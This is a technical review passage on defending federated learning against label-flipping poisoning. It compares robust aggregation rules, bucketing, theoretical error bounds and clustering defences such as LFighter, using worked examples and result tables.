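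Uneven data can lower accuracy even without an attack. When clients train for several passes between rounds, each one moves towards a model that fits its own data, and the average of these models may fit no client's data well. This effect is called client drift. *Poison to Detect* (2025) analyses it in a setting where clients train for four to seven passes per round and flip labels in their own rarest class to detect an attack called targeted overfitting. Its bound on the accuracy loss has one term for false labels and one for drift, and the drift term dominates when β is small. How small β has to be is unknown, because the bound contains a constant that the paper doesn't estimate.

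Clean accuracy barely changes with β in Peng and colleagues' table, partly because their clients sent an update after every gradient step and so had no time to drift apart. With several local passes, both the clean and the poisoned model would probably get worse as β falls. Comparing a poisoned run at β = 0.1 with a clean run on IID data would then overstate the attack's damage by including the effect of drift.

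## Replacing the average with a robust aggregation rule

When a server averages client updates, one extreme update can move the shared model arbitrarily far. A robust aggregation rule replaces the mean to limit that influence. Most of these rules come from research on Byzantine clients and assume that honest updates resemble one another while malicious ones lie further away. Label flipping fits this assumption badly because updates trained on false labels can resemble honest ones, and honest updates can themselves be outliers.

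### The rules

In a given round, the server receives n updates, each a list of d numbers, and at most f of the updates are assumed to be malicious.

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values that the clients sent, or the average of the middle two if n is even. The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time, but it drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. The server has to choose f in advance without knowing how many clients are malicious.

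Krum compares whole updates. With n clients, of which up to f are assumed malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the update with the lowest total as the aggregate. It ignores all the others, including nearly all the honest ones. Multi-Krum uses more of the updates by averaging several of the lowest-scoring ones. Both methods need the distance between every pair of updates, which is 1,225 distances for 50 clients and 499,500 for 1,000.

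*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar et al., 2019) explains that Krum is also weak in large models. Small differences in millions of parameters add up to a large distance between any two honest updates, so an attacker can hide one huge value in an otherwise average update. Bulyan, a later rule, addresses this by running Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then applying a form of trimmed mean to them.

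Norm bounding, which an earlier section introduced, scales every update longer than a limit M down to length M before averaging. In a round of n clients with equal weight, a single client can then move the average by at most M/n from zero. Centred clipping does the same to each update's distance from a reference point v:

aggregate = v + (1/n) Σₖ (xₖ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xₖ − v‖)

Here xₖ is client k's update, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and τ is the clipping limit. The previous round's aggregate is a natural choice for v. With v = 0, centred clipping is the same as norm bounding.

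FABA removes outliers one at a time. The server averages all the updates, discards the one farthest from that average, and repeats this with the remaining updates until it has discarded f of them. It then uses the average of the rest as the aggregate.

| Rule | Malicious share of a round that it tolerates | Server's work |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | None, if clients can send any numbers | nd |
| Coordinate-wise median | Less than 1/2 | nd log n |
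| Trimmed mean | Less than 1/2 | nd log n |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Less than (n − 2)/2n | n²d |
| Bulyan | Up to about (n − 3)/4n | n²d |
| Norm bounding | No fixed limit | nd |
| Centred clipping | Less than 1/2 | nd per pass |
| FABA | Less than 1/3 | fnd |

The shares of malicious clients that the mean, the median, Krum and Bulyan tolerate come from Chang and colleagues, and those for trimmed mean, centred clipping and FABA come from proofs by Peng and colleagues. A rule "tolerates" malicious clients if its result stays within some distance of the honest clients' average, so an attack can still do damage.

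These limits apply to the clients in a single round. If the server draws five of 50 clients and ten of the 50 are malicious, about 26% of rounds include at least two malicious clients, more than the one in five that Krum and FABA can each tolerate.

### One parameter in two rounds

Ten clients with equal weight send their updates for a single parameter. In round A, nine honest clients send 1 and a label flipper sends −1. In round B, one honest client sends 9, the other eight send 0, and the flipper again sends −1. The honest clients' average is 1 in both rounds, so an ideal rule would return 1 both times.

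| Rule | Round A | Round B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Median | 1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean (f = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Krum (f = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| FABA (f = 1) | 1 | −0.11 |
| Norm bounding (M = 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Centred clipping (v = 1, τ = 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.6 |

In round A, the median, trimmed mean, Krum and FABA remove the flipper's influence completely. In round B, they remove the honest client that sent 9. FABA does worst, moving the parameter in the wrong direction. It discards the 9, which is 8.2 from the average of all ten values (0.8), and keeps the flipper's −1, which is only 1.8 away. Zhang and colleagues point out that most robust rules guarantee a result within some distance of the honest average, but not one with the same direction. They describe a model poisoning attack that exploits this.

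A rare class can produce updates like those in Round B. Suppose each of ten clients holds images of a single digit, and a single-layer model has a weight that links one pixel to the score for "4". If only 4s light up that pixel, the client with the 4s raises the weight and the other nine send updates of about 0. The mean raises the weight a little, while the median and trimmed mean leave it where it was. The same happens to every weight that only one client's data would change, so the model may never learn to recognise 4s.

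The mean is off by 0.2 in both rounds. Its error is the flipper's share of the weight (0.1) times the flipper's distance from the honest average (2), regardless of how much the honest clients differ.

The results for norm bounding and centred clipping depend on the limits chosen. With M = 10, norm bounding would return 0.8 in both rounds, because it would not shorten any update.

### Early tests

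*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) is the first systematic study of clients that craft their updates to defeat robust aggregation rules. Fang, Cao and colleagues wrote the attacks as optimisation problems and applied them to four methods whose designers had claimed robustness to Byzantine failures. They also adapted two defences against data poisoning to counter these attacks. One worked well in some cases, but in others neither was effective enough. Peng and colleagues nevertheless cite this work among the evidence that rules designed for model poisoning can also protect against false labels.

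Chang and colleagues tested label flipping alongside three attacks that forge updates. They tested each rule with the largest number of malicious clients below its theoretical limit and reported only the most damaging attack. Among the conventional rules, label flipping was the most damaging attack only for Krum on MNIST, where 25 malicious clients and 28 honest ones reduced accuracy from 93.3% to 89.9%. Even without malicious clients, Krum's accuracy was 3.4 points below the 96.7% reached by plain averaging.

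In every other case, label flipping did no more damage than the reported attack, so the accuracy lost to that attack is an upper limit on the loss from label flipping. For the median on MNIST, the limit is 5.0 points with 27 malicious clients out of 55. For Bulyan, it is 2.8 points on MNIST with eight out of 36, and 13.4 points on CIFAR-10 with four out of 20. For the median on CIFAR-10, the worst attack lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 15.1%, so the limit is too high to be useful.

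The paper also states that plain averaging is vulnerable to all four attacks and performs close to random guessing when a single client among 17 to 33 is malicious. Its figures for plain averaging come from forged updates, and it gives none for label flipping. Tolpegin and colleagues found no loss of recall when one client in 50 flipped labels, so it seems very unlikely that one label-flipping client in 33 could ruin a model.

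In Chang and colleagues' method, Cronus, each client sends its model's predictions on a shared set of unlabelled public examples, and the server combines them with a robust average. The prediction for each example has only one number per class, whereas a model update has one per parameter. Label flipping was the most damaging attack on Cronus for three of the four datasets, although it lowered accuracy by only 1.3 to 1.6 points when almost half of the clients were malicious. Forged updates are probably less of a threat when clients can send only predictions. But Cronus lowers accuracy when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 88.4% for plain averaging.

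### Uneven data and bucketing

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that several of these rules fail on uneven data even when every client is honest. They trained on MNIST with 20 clients, after removing examples so that each class had only a fraction as many as the one before.

| Rule | Accuracy, IID clients | Accuracy, non-IID clients |
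|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models trained on non-IID data with Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three largest classes. A model that has learned only three of ten classes can score at most about 30% on a balanced test set, so the test data must have been as imbalanced as the training data. The models could therefore reach 80% to 90% accuracy without learning the other seven or eight classes. Larger batches would not help, because the updates differ due to the clients' different data and not just random noise.

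Malicious clients can exploit the same weakness without sending unusual updates. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, they all copy one honest client's update. With five malicious clients out of 25, accuracy on non-IID data was 92.7% for the mean, 91.5% for centred clipping, 64.3% for the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% for Krum. On IID data, accuracy stayed above 90% with all the rules.

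Karimireddy et al. (2022) propose bucketing to reduce the differences between updates before aggregation. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of size s, averages each bucket, and applies the robust rule to the averages. In their analysis, the variance between honest buckets falls by a factor of s, but the share of buckets containing a malicious update can rise by the same factor. If 5% of clients are malicious, buckets of four can raise the malicious share to 20%. This is still below the 25% limit they prove for Krum with bucketing, and the limit for the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median is 50%.

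Suppose each honest client sends 1 or −1, and one more client sends −1 than sends 1. The true average is close to 0, but the median is −1. If we pair the clients at random and average each pair's values, about half of the averages are 0, so the median of the averages is usually 0.

Bucketing doesn't help in round B, however. With buckets of two, the 9 and the −1 are usually each paired with a 0, giving averages of 4.5, −0.5, 0, 0 and 0, whose median is still 0. Buckets of five would give 0.8, but only because the median of two averages is their mean. With only two buckets, one containing a malicious client is also no longer in the minority. Bucketing helps when many honest clients differ from one another, but much less when a single client holds a class.

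Karimireddy and colleagues prove that rules with bucketing achieve the best possible error, up to constant factors, but their proof is for Byzantine clients, which have far more freedom than label flippers.

### When the mean has the smaller error

Peng and colleagues analysed federated learning in which malicious clients can falsify labels but otherwise follow the training procedure. They compared aggregation rules by their learning error, which is the squared length of the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, averaged over training. A learning error of zero would mean that training had reached a point where no small change to the model lowers that loss. Three quantities determine how large the error can be.

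The heterogeneity ξ is the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and the average gradient of all honest clients. It is small for IID data and grows as honest clients' data diverge. The disturbance A is the same distance for malicious clients. The third quantity, ρ, describes the aggregation rule. A rule is ρ-robust if, for any updates,

‖result − ȳ‖ ≤ ρ × maxₖ ‖yₖ − ȳ‖

where ȳ is the honest clients' average and the maximum is over honest clients only. A smaller ρ means that the result lies closer to the honest average, relative to how much the honest updates differ.

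In round B, the median is 1 away from the honest average, and the most distant honest value is 8 away, so the median's ρ cannot be less than 1/8. No rule can have a smaller ρ when one client in ten is malicious. Suppose the server receives nine 0s and one 9. If the 9 is false, the honest average is 0. If the 9 is honest and one of the 0s is false, the honest average is 1. The server receives the same list in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. In the first case, all honest values are 0, so a ρ-robust rule must return exactly 0. In the second case, that answer is 1 away from the honest average and the 9 is 8 away, so ρ must be at least 1/8. In general, Peng and colleagues prove that ρ must be at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1, and that no rule can be ρ-robust if half or more of the clients are malicious.

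The mean isn't ρ-robust for any ρ. In round A, all honest clients agree, so a ρ-robust rule would have to return exactly 1, but the mean returns 0.8. The mean is still within δA of the honest average, because malicious clients have a total weight of δ and their values are at most A from the honest average.

The main theorems follow from these two limits. After long training, the remaining error is at most

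- 15ρ²ξ² for a ρ-robust rule, and
- 15δ²A² for the mean.

The remaining terms shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any rule whose result doesn't depend on which clients are malicious, there is a case in which the error is at least δ² × min(A², ξ²) / 8. The proof is similar to the example with nine 0s and one 9. It uses two federations whose clients have the same losses but different honest members, so any rule that works well in one must work badly in the other. A server with trustworthy data could tell the two apart, so the bound doesn't cover defences that use such data.

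The mean therefore has the better guarantee when δA is less than ρξ. With one malicious client in ten, the mean has a better guarantee than even a rule with the smallest possible ρ if A is less than 1.25ξ. Robust rules have the advantage when honest clients have similar data, because ξ is then small while A stays large. If the honest clients' data are very different, ξ can be as large as A, which favors the mean.

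The table gives the error when A and ξ are the same size. The last column gives the proven ρ when one of ten clients is malicious, as in Peng and colleagues' main experiments. For the mean, it gives δ, which plays the same role when A = ξ.

| Rule | Order of the error | Formula for ρ | ρ, one malicious client in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)² | 3δ / (1 − 2δ) × min(√d, √R) | 1.13 |
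| Centred clipping | δξ² | √(24δ) | 1.55 |
| FABA | δ²ξ² / (1 − 3δ)² | 2δ / (1 − 3δ) | 0.29 |
| Mean | δ²ξ² | (δ) | 0.10 |
| Lower bound for any rule | δ²ξ² | – | – |

R is the number of honest clients. The error order given for the trimmed mean omits the factor min(d, R), so in a large federation its guarantee is weaker than the one in the second column. The error of FABA grows without limit as δ approaches 1/3, and the error of the trimmed mean does so as δ approaches 1/2.

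These are worst-case guarantees, and some are loose. A server that picked a random honest client's update would have a ρ of at most 1, which is a better guarantee than the trimmed mean or centred clipping has in the table, though both rules usually do much better than their guarantees in practice. Peng and colleagues call the mean "order-optimal" because its error and the lower bound have the same formula apart from constants. Those constants are 15 and 1/8, so the true worst case could be anywhere in a 120-fold range. The theorems show that no rule can improve on the mean by more than a constant factor in this setting, but not that the mean beats any particular rule on real data.

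### Why false labels cause limited disturbance

The guarantee for the mean depends on A being finite. In softmax regression, the gradient for a class's weights is the input multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's score. That derivative lies between −1 and 1 for any label, so the gradient cannot be much longer than the input.

Peng and colleagues prove that, for non-negative inputs and K classes, A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average input of any client. A client that forges its update isn't subject to this limit. If the flipper in round A sent −1,000 instead of −1, the mean would be −99.1, while the median would still be 1.

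When each honest client holds one class that no other client has, ξ is also at least (1 − 1/R)(1 − 1/K) times that average length. With nine honest clients and ten classes, ξ is at least 0.8 times the length, while A could be up to 6.3 times the length, so the theory allows A to be up to about 7.9 times ξ. But the mean has a better guarantee than FABA only if A is less than about 2.9 times ξ, so the proof alone doesn't show which rule is better with ten clients.

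In the experiments, ξ and A were close when each client held one class, both for softmax regression and for the two neural networks tested. ξ was smaller when the data were spread more evenly across clients. There is no proof that A is bounded for neural networks, but it stayed bounded throughout training in these tests.

### The experiments

Peng and colleagues tested ten clients, all taking part in every round, with one malicious client that flipped labels by the reversal or dynamic rule described earlier. They trained softmax regression and a small two-layer network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The data were IID, mildly uneven (β = 1) or split so that each client held one class. They compared the mean with trimmed mean, centred clipping, FABA and LFighter, a defence that groups similar updates and discards the group it identifies as malicious.

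| Model | IID | β = 1 | One class per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | Mean clearly behind the others | FABA and LFighter best | Mean best |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | All close to the unattacked run | All close to the unattacked run | Mean best, trimmed mean fails |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | All close, except centred clipping under dynamic flipping | Mean, FABA and LFighter best | Mean best, trimmed mean fails |

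The mean clearly beat the other rules only in the most uneven split, and every rule did worse there than in a run without an attack. Round B probably explains why the trimmed mean failed. When each client holds one class, the largest value for many weights comes from the only client with examples of the relevant class, and the trimmed mean discards that value. In runs with two or three malicious clients out of ten, all rules did worse, but the mean generally still did best when each client held one class.

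The last section gave the plain-averaging results of a second set of runs, in which the two-layer network trained on data split with different values of β. The results for the other rules show how much each defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack, as well as how well it protects against one. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent when the client flipped none of its labels, then when it reversed all of them.

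| β | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 / 94.2 | 93.6 / 94.0 | 93.9 / 94.1 | 93.6 / 94.3 | 94.0 / 92.7 |
| 0.1 | 94.1 / 83.3 | 92.5 / 83.1 | 94.0 / 94.3 | 91.7 / 94.5 | 91.3 / 80.5 |
| 0.05 | 94.7 / 85.7 | 93.2 / 89.5 | 89.8 / 93.8 | 86.2 / 93.7 | 87.6 / 81.1 |
| 0.03 | 94.3 / 83.1 | 93.0 / 81.5 | 86.3 / 74.4 | 85.2 / 94.0 | 85.2 / 75.1 |
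| 0.01 | 94.6 / 85.1 | 91.6 / 82.8 | 86.8 / 77.3 | 86.8 / 81.6 | 80.1 / 72.6 |

When the client reversed all its labels, the mean lost about 11 points at β = 0.1, while FABA and LFighter lost none. At β = 0.03, LFighter was still almost 11 points ahead of the mean, although FABA had fallen well behind. The mean was the best rule only at β = 0.01.

Without an attack, FABA and LFighter scored about 8 points lower than the mean at β = 0.01. In a ten-class problem, that is close to misclassifying one whole class. Both rules discard updates even when every client is honest, and at β = 0.01 a discarded client may have held nearly all the examples of a digit.

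LFighter and FABA were each more accurate under some attacks than under none. At β = 0.05, LFighter reached 86.2% when no labels were flipped and 93.7% when one client flipped all of its labels. This is probably because a client with fully reversed labels stands out, so LFighter discards it and keeps the honest ones. When the attacker flips fewer labels, an honest client with unusual data can look more suspicious than the attacker. FABA followed a similar pattern at β = 0.1, where its accuracy fell from 94.0% without an attack to 90.0% when the client flipped 60% of its labels, then rose to 94.3% at 80%. Testing only with all labels flipped would have missed FABA's worst result at this β.

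The full set covers six values of β and six flipping probabilities, including zero. The mean was the best rule in 21 of these 36 settings, LFighter in 11 and FABA in four. Six of the mean's wins were in settings with no false labels, so it won half of the 30 settings with an attack. Many of the margins at β = 1 and above are a fraction of a point, too small to rank the rules on one accuracy figure per setting. The large margins matter more. The mean led the next best rule by at most 4.8 points, but it trailed the best rule by as much as 11.2.

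The mean, however, had the highest minimum accuracy across the 36 settings, at 83.1%, compared with 81.5% for centred clipping, 78.6% for LFighter, 74.4% for FABA and 72.6% for the trimmed mean. On these figures, it is a reasonable choice for an operator who doesn't know how uneven the clients' data are. LFighter and FABA are better choices when the data are known to be only moderately uneven and the operator fears a client that flips all its labels.

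### Where these results apply

Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when clients' data are sufficiently uneven, or when the disturbance from false labels is comparable to the differences between honest clients. An operator cannot check either condition directly, because doing so requires knowing which clients are honest.

The set-up is also simpler than most federated learning. All clients have the same number of examples and take part in every round, so the theorems don't cover rounds in which the server happens to draw several malicious clients. Each client computes a gradient on a single example and sends a running average of its recent gradients, so the theorems also don't cover local training over several passes, which favours the attacker.

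The experiments report only overall accuracy, and each label-flipping attack affects all ten classes, so the results don't show which rule best protects a single class when an attacker relabels, for example, airplanes as birds.

The argument for the mean also fails if a malicious client can write its own update. Norm bounding is a possible compromise. With M = 10 in the one-parameter example, it leaves the honest 9 in round B unchanged and shortens a forged −1,000 to −10, which changes the result in round A from −99.1 to −0.1. That is still far from 1, but one client can no longer move the parameter by an arbitrary amount. Norm bounding also worked well against small fractions of label flippers in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests.

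### Federations without a server

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to decentralised learning, where clients exchange models directly with their neighbours in a network. It compares robust rules with a weighted mean, in which each client averages its own model with those of its neighbours, using weights that give every client's model the same total influence on the network. With these weights, the error of the weighted mean doesn't depend on the shape of the network, unlike the errors of the robust rules.

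They give three situations in which the weighted mean can do better if the data are uneven enough. In one, the malicious share among some honest client's neighbours is larger than the share in the whole network. Suppose one of 100 clients is malicious, and an honest client has only three neighbours, including the malicious one. The honest client combines its own model with its neighbours' three, so 25% of the models it combines are malicious, compared with 1% of clients in the network. A robust rule has to cope with the 25%, while the weighted mean's error depends on the 1%.

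In another situation, groups of honest clients are connected only through malicious ones. If a robust rule excludes the malicious clients, these groups can no longer learn from each other. With the weighted mean they still can, since a malicious client that follows the protocol also passes on what it has learned from its honest neighbours. In the third situation, there are few links between honest clients, and a high share of some client's neighbours are malicious.

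The paper illustrates this with softmax regression on MNIST. Ten clients held one digit each, and one of them reversed its labels. The weighted mean stayed accurate on both networks tested. On one of them, a fan-shaped network, five robust rules, including trimmed mean, FABA and centred clipping, lost much of their accuracy and did worse than the weighted mean. The experiment used the same extreme split that favoured the mean in the earlier work, so it doesn't show how the rules would compare on more evenly spread data.

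## Finding malicious clients by clustering their updates

The robust rules in the last section treat every parameter alike, but flipping labels from one class to another changes a small, predictable part of the model far more than the rest. Clustering defences take that part of each client's update, group similar updates and discard the group that seems to come from false labels. The server needs access to each client's individual update, which secure aggregation prevents unless the clustering also runs under encryption.

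### The trace a flip leaves

In the last layer of a classifier, each class c has its own weight vector w_c. Its raw score for an image is the product of w_c and the feature vector h that the earlier layers compute, plus a constant called the bias. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. As shown earlier, the derivative of the loss with respect to a score is p − 1 for the labelled class and p for every other class. The gradient for the weights of class c is therefore

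∂L/∂w_c = (p_c − 1[c = y]) h

where y is the label and 1[c = y] equals 1 if c is the labelled class and 0 otherwise. The gradient for the bias is the bracket alone.

Suppose the model gives an airplane photo a probability of 0.9 for airplane and 0.05 for bird. With the true label, the multipliers of h are −0.1 for the airplane weights and +0.05 for the bird weights. With the false label "bird", they are +0.9 and −0.95. Both signs flip, and the two multipliers, taken as a vector, are almost 12 times as long. The other eight classes have the same multipliers under both labels.

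Changing the label changes both multipliers by 1, whatever the model predicts, but the false gradient grows relative to the honest one during training.

| State of the model | p(airplane) | p(bird) | True label | False label | Length, false ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9, +0.1 | +0.1, −0.9 | 1 |
| Partly trained | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5, +0.1 | +0.5, −0.9 | 2 |
| Well trained | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.1, +0.05 | +0.9, −0.95 | 11.7 |
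| Almost certain | 0.99 | 0.005 | −0.01, +0.005 | +0.99, −0.995 | 126 |
| Has learned the flip | 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.95, +0.9 | +0.05, −0.1 | 0.09 |

Early in training, honest clients also send long gradients, because the model still gets most images wrong. As it improves, their gradients shrink towards zero in all ten classes, which makes the false labels easier to detect. The last row shows why a defence should start before the attack succeeds. Once the model has learned to classify airplanes as birds, its predictions conflict with the honest clients' labels instead of the malicious clients' labels.

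An update combines gradients from many images and many steps. Suppose 100 of a client's 1,000 images are airplanes. Under true labels, they contribute −0.01 times their average feature vector to the client's mean gradient for the airplane output, and +0.005 times that vector to its mean gradient for the false label's output. Under false labels, these contributions become +0.09 and −0.095 times the vector. The other 900 images contribute the same amount either way. If the client trains for several passes, its copy of the model starts to learn the false label, so later steps add less to the trace that the flipped labels leave in the update.

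### Why comparisons of whole updates miss it

In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues measured how much of the attack's trace survives in the updates of a large network. They used ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They trained one client with correct labels, then again with its cats relabelled as dogs, and compared the two updates.

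| Part of the update | Length, true labels | Length, false labels | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |
| Output weights for cat and dog | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Output weights for the other eight classes | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

The two whole updates have almost the same length and direction. Based on their lengths and the angle between them, they are about 2,500 apart, while their output layers are only about 100 apart. The output layer therefore accounts for less than 0.2% of the squared distance. A rule such as Krum compares squared distances over all parameters, so the output layer has little effect on the distances it uses, even though the two updates differ most clearly there.

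Jebreel and colleagues give three reasons. The error signal that reaches an earlier layer mixes contributions from every class. The first layers mostly extract features useful for all classes. Many parameters in a deep network are also redundant, so they add noise to a comparison.

They also plotted the updates by their first two principal components, the two directions along which the updates vary most. On MNIST, with IID data and a network of about 22,000 parameters, the 30 malicious clients out of 100 were separate from the honest ones even when the plot used whole updates. On CIFAR-10, with IID data and ResNet18, the six malicious clients out of 20 were separate only when the plot used the output layer or the source and target weights. With mildly uneven data (β = 1), only the source and target weights separated them clearly.

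### Auror and principal components

Auror (2016) is an early clustering defence. It looks for indicative features, which are parameters whose values split the clients into two distinct groups, and treats clients in the smaller group as suspects. The output bias for the airplane class would be one such parameter. If airplanes make up a tenth of each client's data and the clients are otherwise alike, a client that relabels all its airplanes sends a mean gradient for that bias about 0.1 higher than an honest client's.

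When clients hold different classes, honest clients' updates also form clusters. Jebreel and colleagues criticise Auror for assuming IID data and for requiring the server to know something about the training data's distribution. *Dynamic Asynchronous Anti Poisoning Federated Deep Learning with Blockchain-Based Reputation-Aware Solutions* adds that Auror relies on malicious clients sending poisoned parameters continually, so it cannot stop an attack that lasts a single round.

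In a method Tolpegin and colleagues proposed in 2020, the server subtracts the shared model from each client's model and keeps only the parameters connected to the output for the suspected source class. It collects these differences over many rounds, standardises each parameter to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and reduces the differences to two principal components, so that each update becomes a point on a plot. If the server doesn't know the source class, it repeats the procedure for every class. It doesn't need to know the target class, because any flip away from the source class affects the source class's weights.

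The tests used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with IID data and 2%, 4%, 10% and 20% of clients malicious. In every plot, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate group. The plots covered rounds 10 to 200, so the separation persisted as honest updates changed during training.

The experiment produces only plots, with no rule for deciding which points are malicious, no detection rate and no count of honest clients that such a rule would exclude. Pooling the rounds also makes the task easier. With five clients per round, 190 rounds give 950 points, of which a single malicious client among 50 supplies about 19. Tolpegin and colleagues suggest clustering before the server aggregates each round, but the server would then have only five points. Their results better support identifying malicious clients from past rounds and blocking them from later ones. That could still be worthwhile, since models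 recovered quickly once early poisoning stopped.

*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* describes a similar approach by Erbil and Gursoy. They place selected parameters in a low-dimensional space and separate the updates with X-Means, a clustering method that chooses the number of clusters automatically. They identified up to 95% of malicious updates. That is the best case, and the server's operator would also need to know how many honest updates the method removes.

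### LFighter

Jebreel and colleagues turned the output-layer trace into an automatic filter, which became known as LFighter. They released it in 2022 and published it in *Neural Networks* in 2024. The server doesn't need to know the source class, the target class or the number of malicious clients. For IID or mildly uneven data, the server takes the following steps in each round.

1. It subtracts each client's new model from the shared model and divides by the learning rate, which gives an approximate gradient, and keeps the output layer.
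2. It measures the length of the gradient for each class's weights, adds these lengths over all clients, and takes the two classes with the highest totals as the likely source and target.
3. It extracts the gradients for those two classes from every client and splits the clients into two clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
4. It scores each cluster and discards the one with the lower score.
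5. It averages the remaining clients' models with FedAvg.

To score a cluster, the server finds the largest angle between each client's gradient and any other in the cluster, averages these angles, and multiplies the average by the cluster's share of the clients. A cluster of malicious clients usually has a low score because it is small and its gradients point in similar directions.

The next table applies this rule to 20 clients, with invented angles.

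| Clients in the two clusters | First cluster's score | Second cluster's score | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 malicious, 14 honest | 0.3 × 20° = 6 | 0.7 × 60° = 42 | The 6 malicious clients |
| 12 malicious, 8 honest | 0.6 × 20° = 12 | 0.4 × 60° = 24 | The 12 malicious clients |
| 16 malicious, 4 honest | 0.8 × 20° = 16 | 0.2 × 60° = 12 | The 4 honest clients |
| 8 honest, 12 honest | 0.4 × 50° = 20 | 0.6 × 60° = 36 | 8 honest clients |

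When each client holds only one class, two clusters are not enough, because honest clients form one cluster per class. In this case, LFighter uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance. For each cluster, the server finds the class with the longest gradient. If this class is the same for two clusters, the server discards the smaller cluster, assuming that the larger one holds honest examples of the target class. It also discards every client that HDBSCAN does not assign to a cluster, to catch a lone attacker.

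The server first has to decide which procedure to use. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that it look at the shape of the clusters, ask clients which classes they hold, or read the signs of the bias gradients, which are negative for classes a client holds and positive for the others. A malicious client could lie about its classes, and its false labels would also change the signs, so a client that relabels all its airplanes as birds would appear to hold no airplanes.

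### LFighter against its rivals

The tests covered three datasets.

- On MNIST, 100 clients trained the small network for 200 rounds, and malicious clients relabelled 7s as 1s. The data were IID, mildly uneven (β = 1) or split so that each client held one class.
- On CIFAR-10, 20 clients trained ResNet18 for 100 rounds, and malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats. The data were IID or mildly uneven.
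- On IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews, 20 clients trained a text classifier with about 12 million parameters for 50 rounds on IID data, and malicious clients relabelled positive reviews as negative.

The experiments compared LFighter with plain averaging, the median, the repeated median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble one another. The share of malicious clients ranged from 0% to 50%.

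On MNIST with IID data, every defence except FoolsGold worked similarly well with up to 40% malicious clients. FoolsGold failed as soon as there were any attackers, because the honest clients' updates were also very similar. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, only LFighter and FoolsGold remained effective as the share of malicious clients rose, and with mildly uneven data, only LFighter did. On the film reviews, LFighter and FoolsGold were almost equal and ahead of the rest.

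The paper presents accuracy, source-class recall and attack success rate in charts. It compares stability numerically, using the coefficient of variation of source-class recall over training. The table shows this coefficient when 40% of clients are malicious, with an unattacked run of plain averaging for reference. Lower values mean steadier recall.

| Data | Mean, no attack | Mean | Median | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | LFighter |
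|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 6.39 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, β = 1 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.35 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, one class per client | 0.27 | 0.77 | 3.07 | – | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, β = 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| IMDB, IID | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.27 | – | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A dash means that recall was zero in every round. LFighter's coefficient was close to that of the unattacked run in five of the six settings. The exception was MNIST with β = 1, where it was three times as high as in the unattacked run and only slightly lower than with undefended averaging. With 50% malicious clients, LFighter still had the lowest coefficient in five settings and tied with FoolsGold on the film reviews. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, its coefficient rose from 0.14 to 0.24.

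A low coefficient doesn't prove that a model is good, since consistently low recall would also produce a low coefficient. But on CIFAR-10 with IID data, Jebreel and colleagues report that LFighter excluded every malicious client and kept every honest one, even when half of the clients were malicious. These are strong results for a large network, but all the attacks flipped a single pair of classes, and every client took part in every round.

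### When clustering removes the wrong clients

When k-means is set to find two clusters, it returns two even if every client is honest, and LFighter then discards one. In Tolpegin and colleagues' default set-up, about 58% of rounds contain no malicious client, so a filter like this would exclude honest clients in most rounds. This does little harm when clients have similar data, because the remaining clients can stand in for the excluded ones. Without an attack, LFighter's coefficient of variation on CIFAR-10 matched that of plain averaging. The problem matters much more when clients have different data. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also object to forcing clients into two clusters.

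Small rounds cause another problem. In the LFighter algorithm as written, a cluster with one client has an average angle of zero, so it always gets the lowest score. This works well when one of five clients is malicious, but if all five are honest and k-means puts the most unusual one in its own cluster, the server discards that client.

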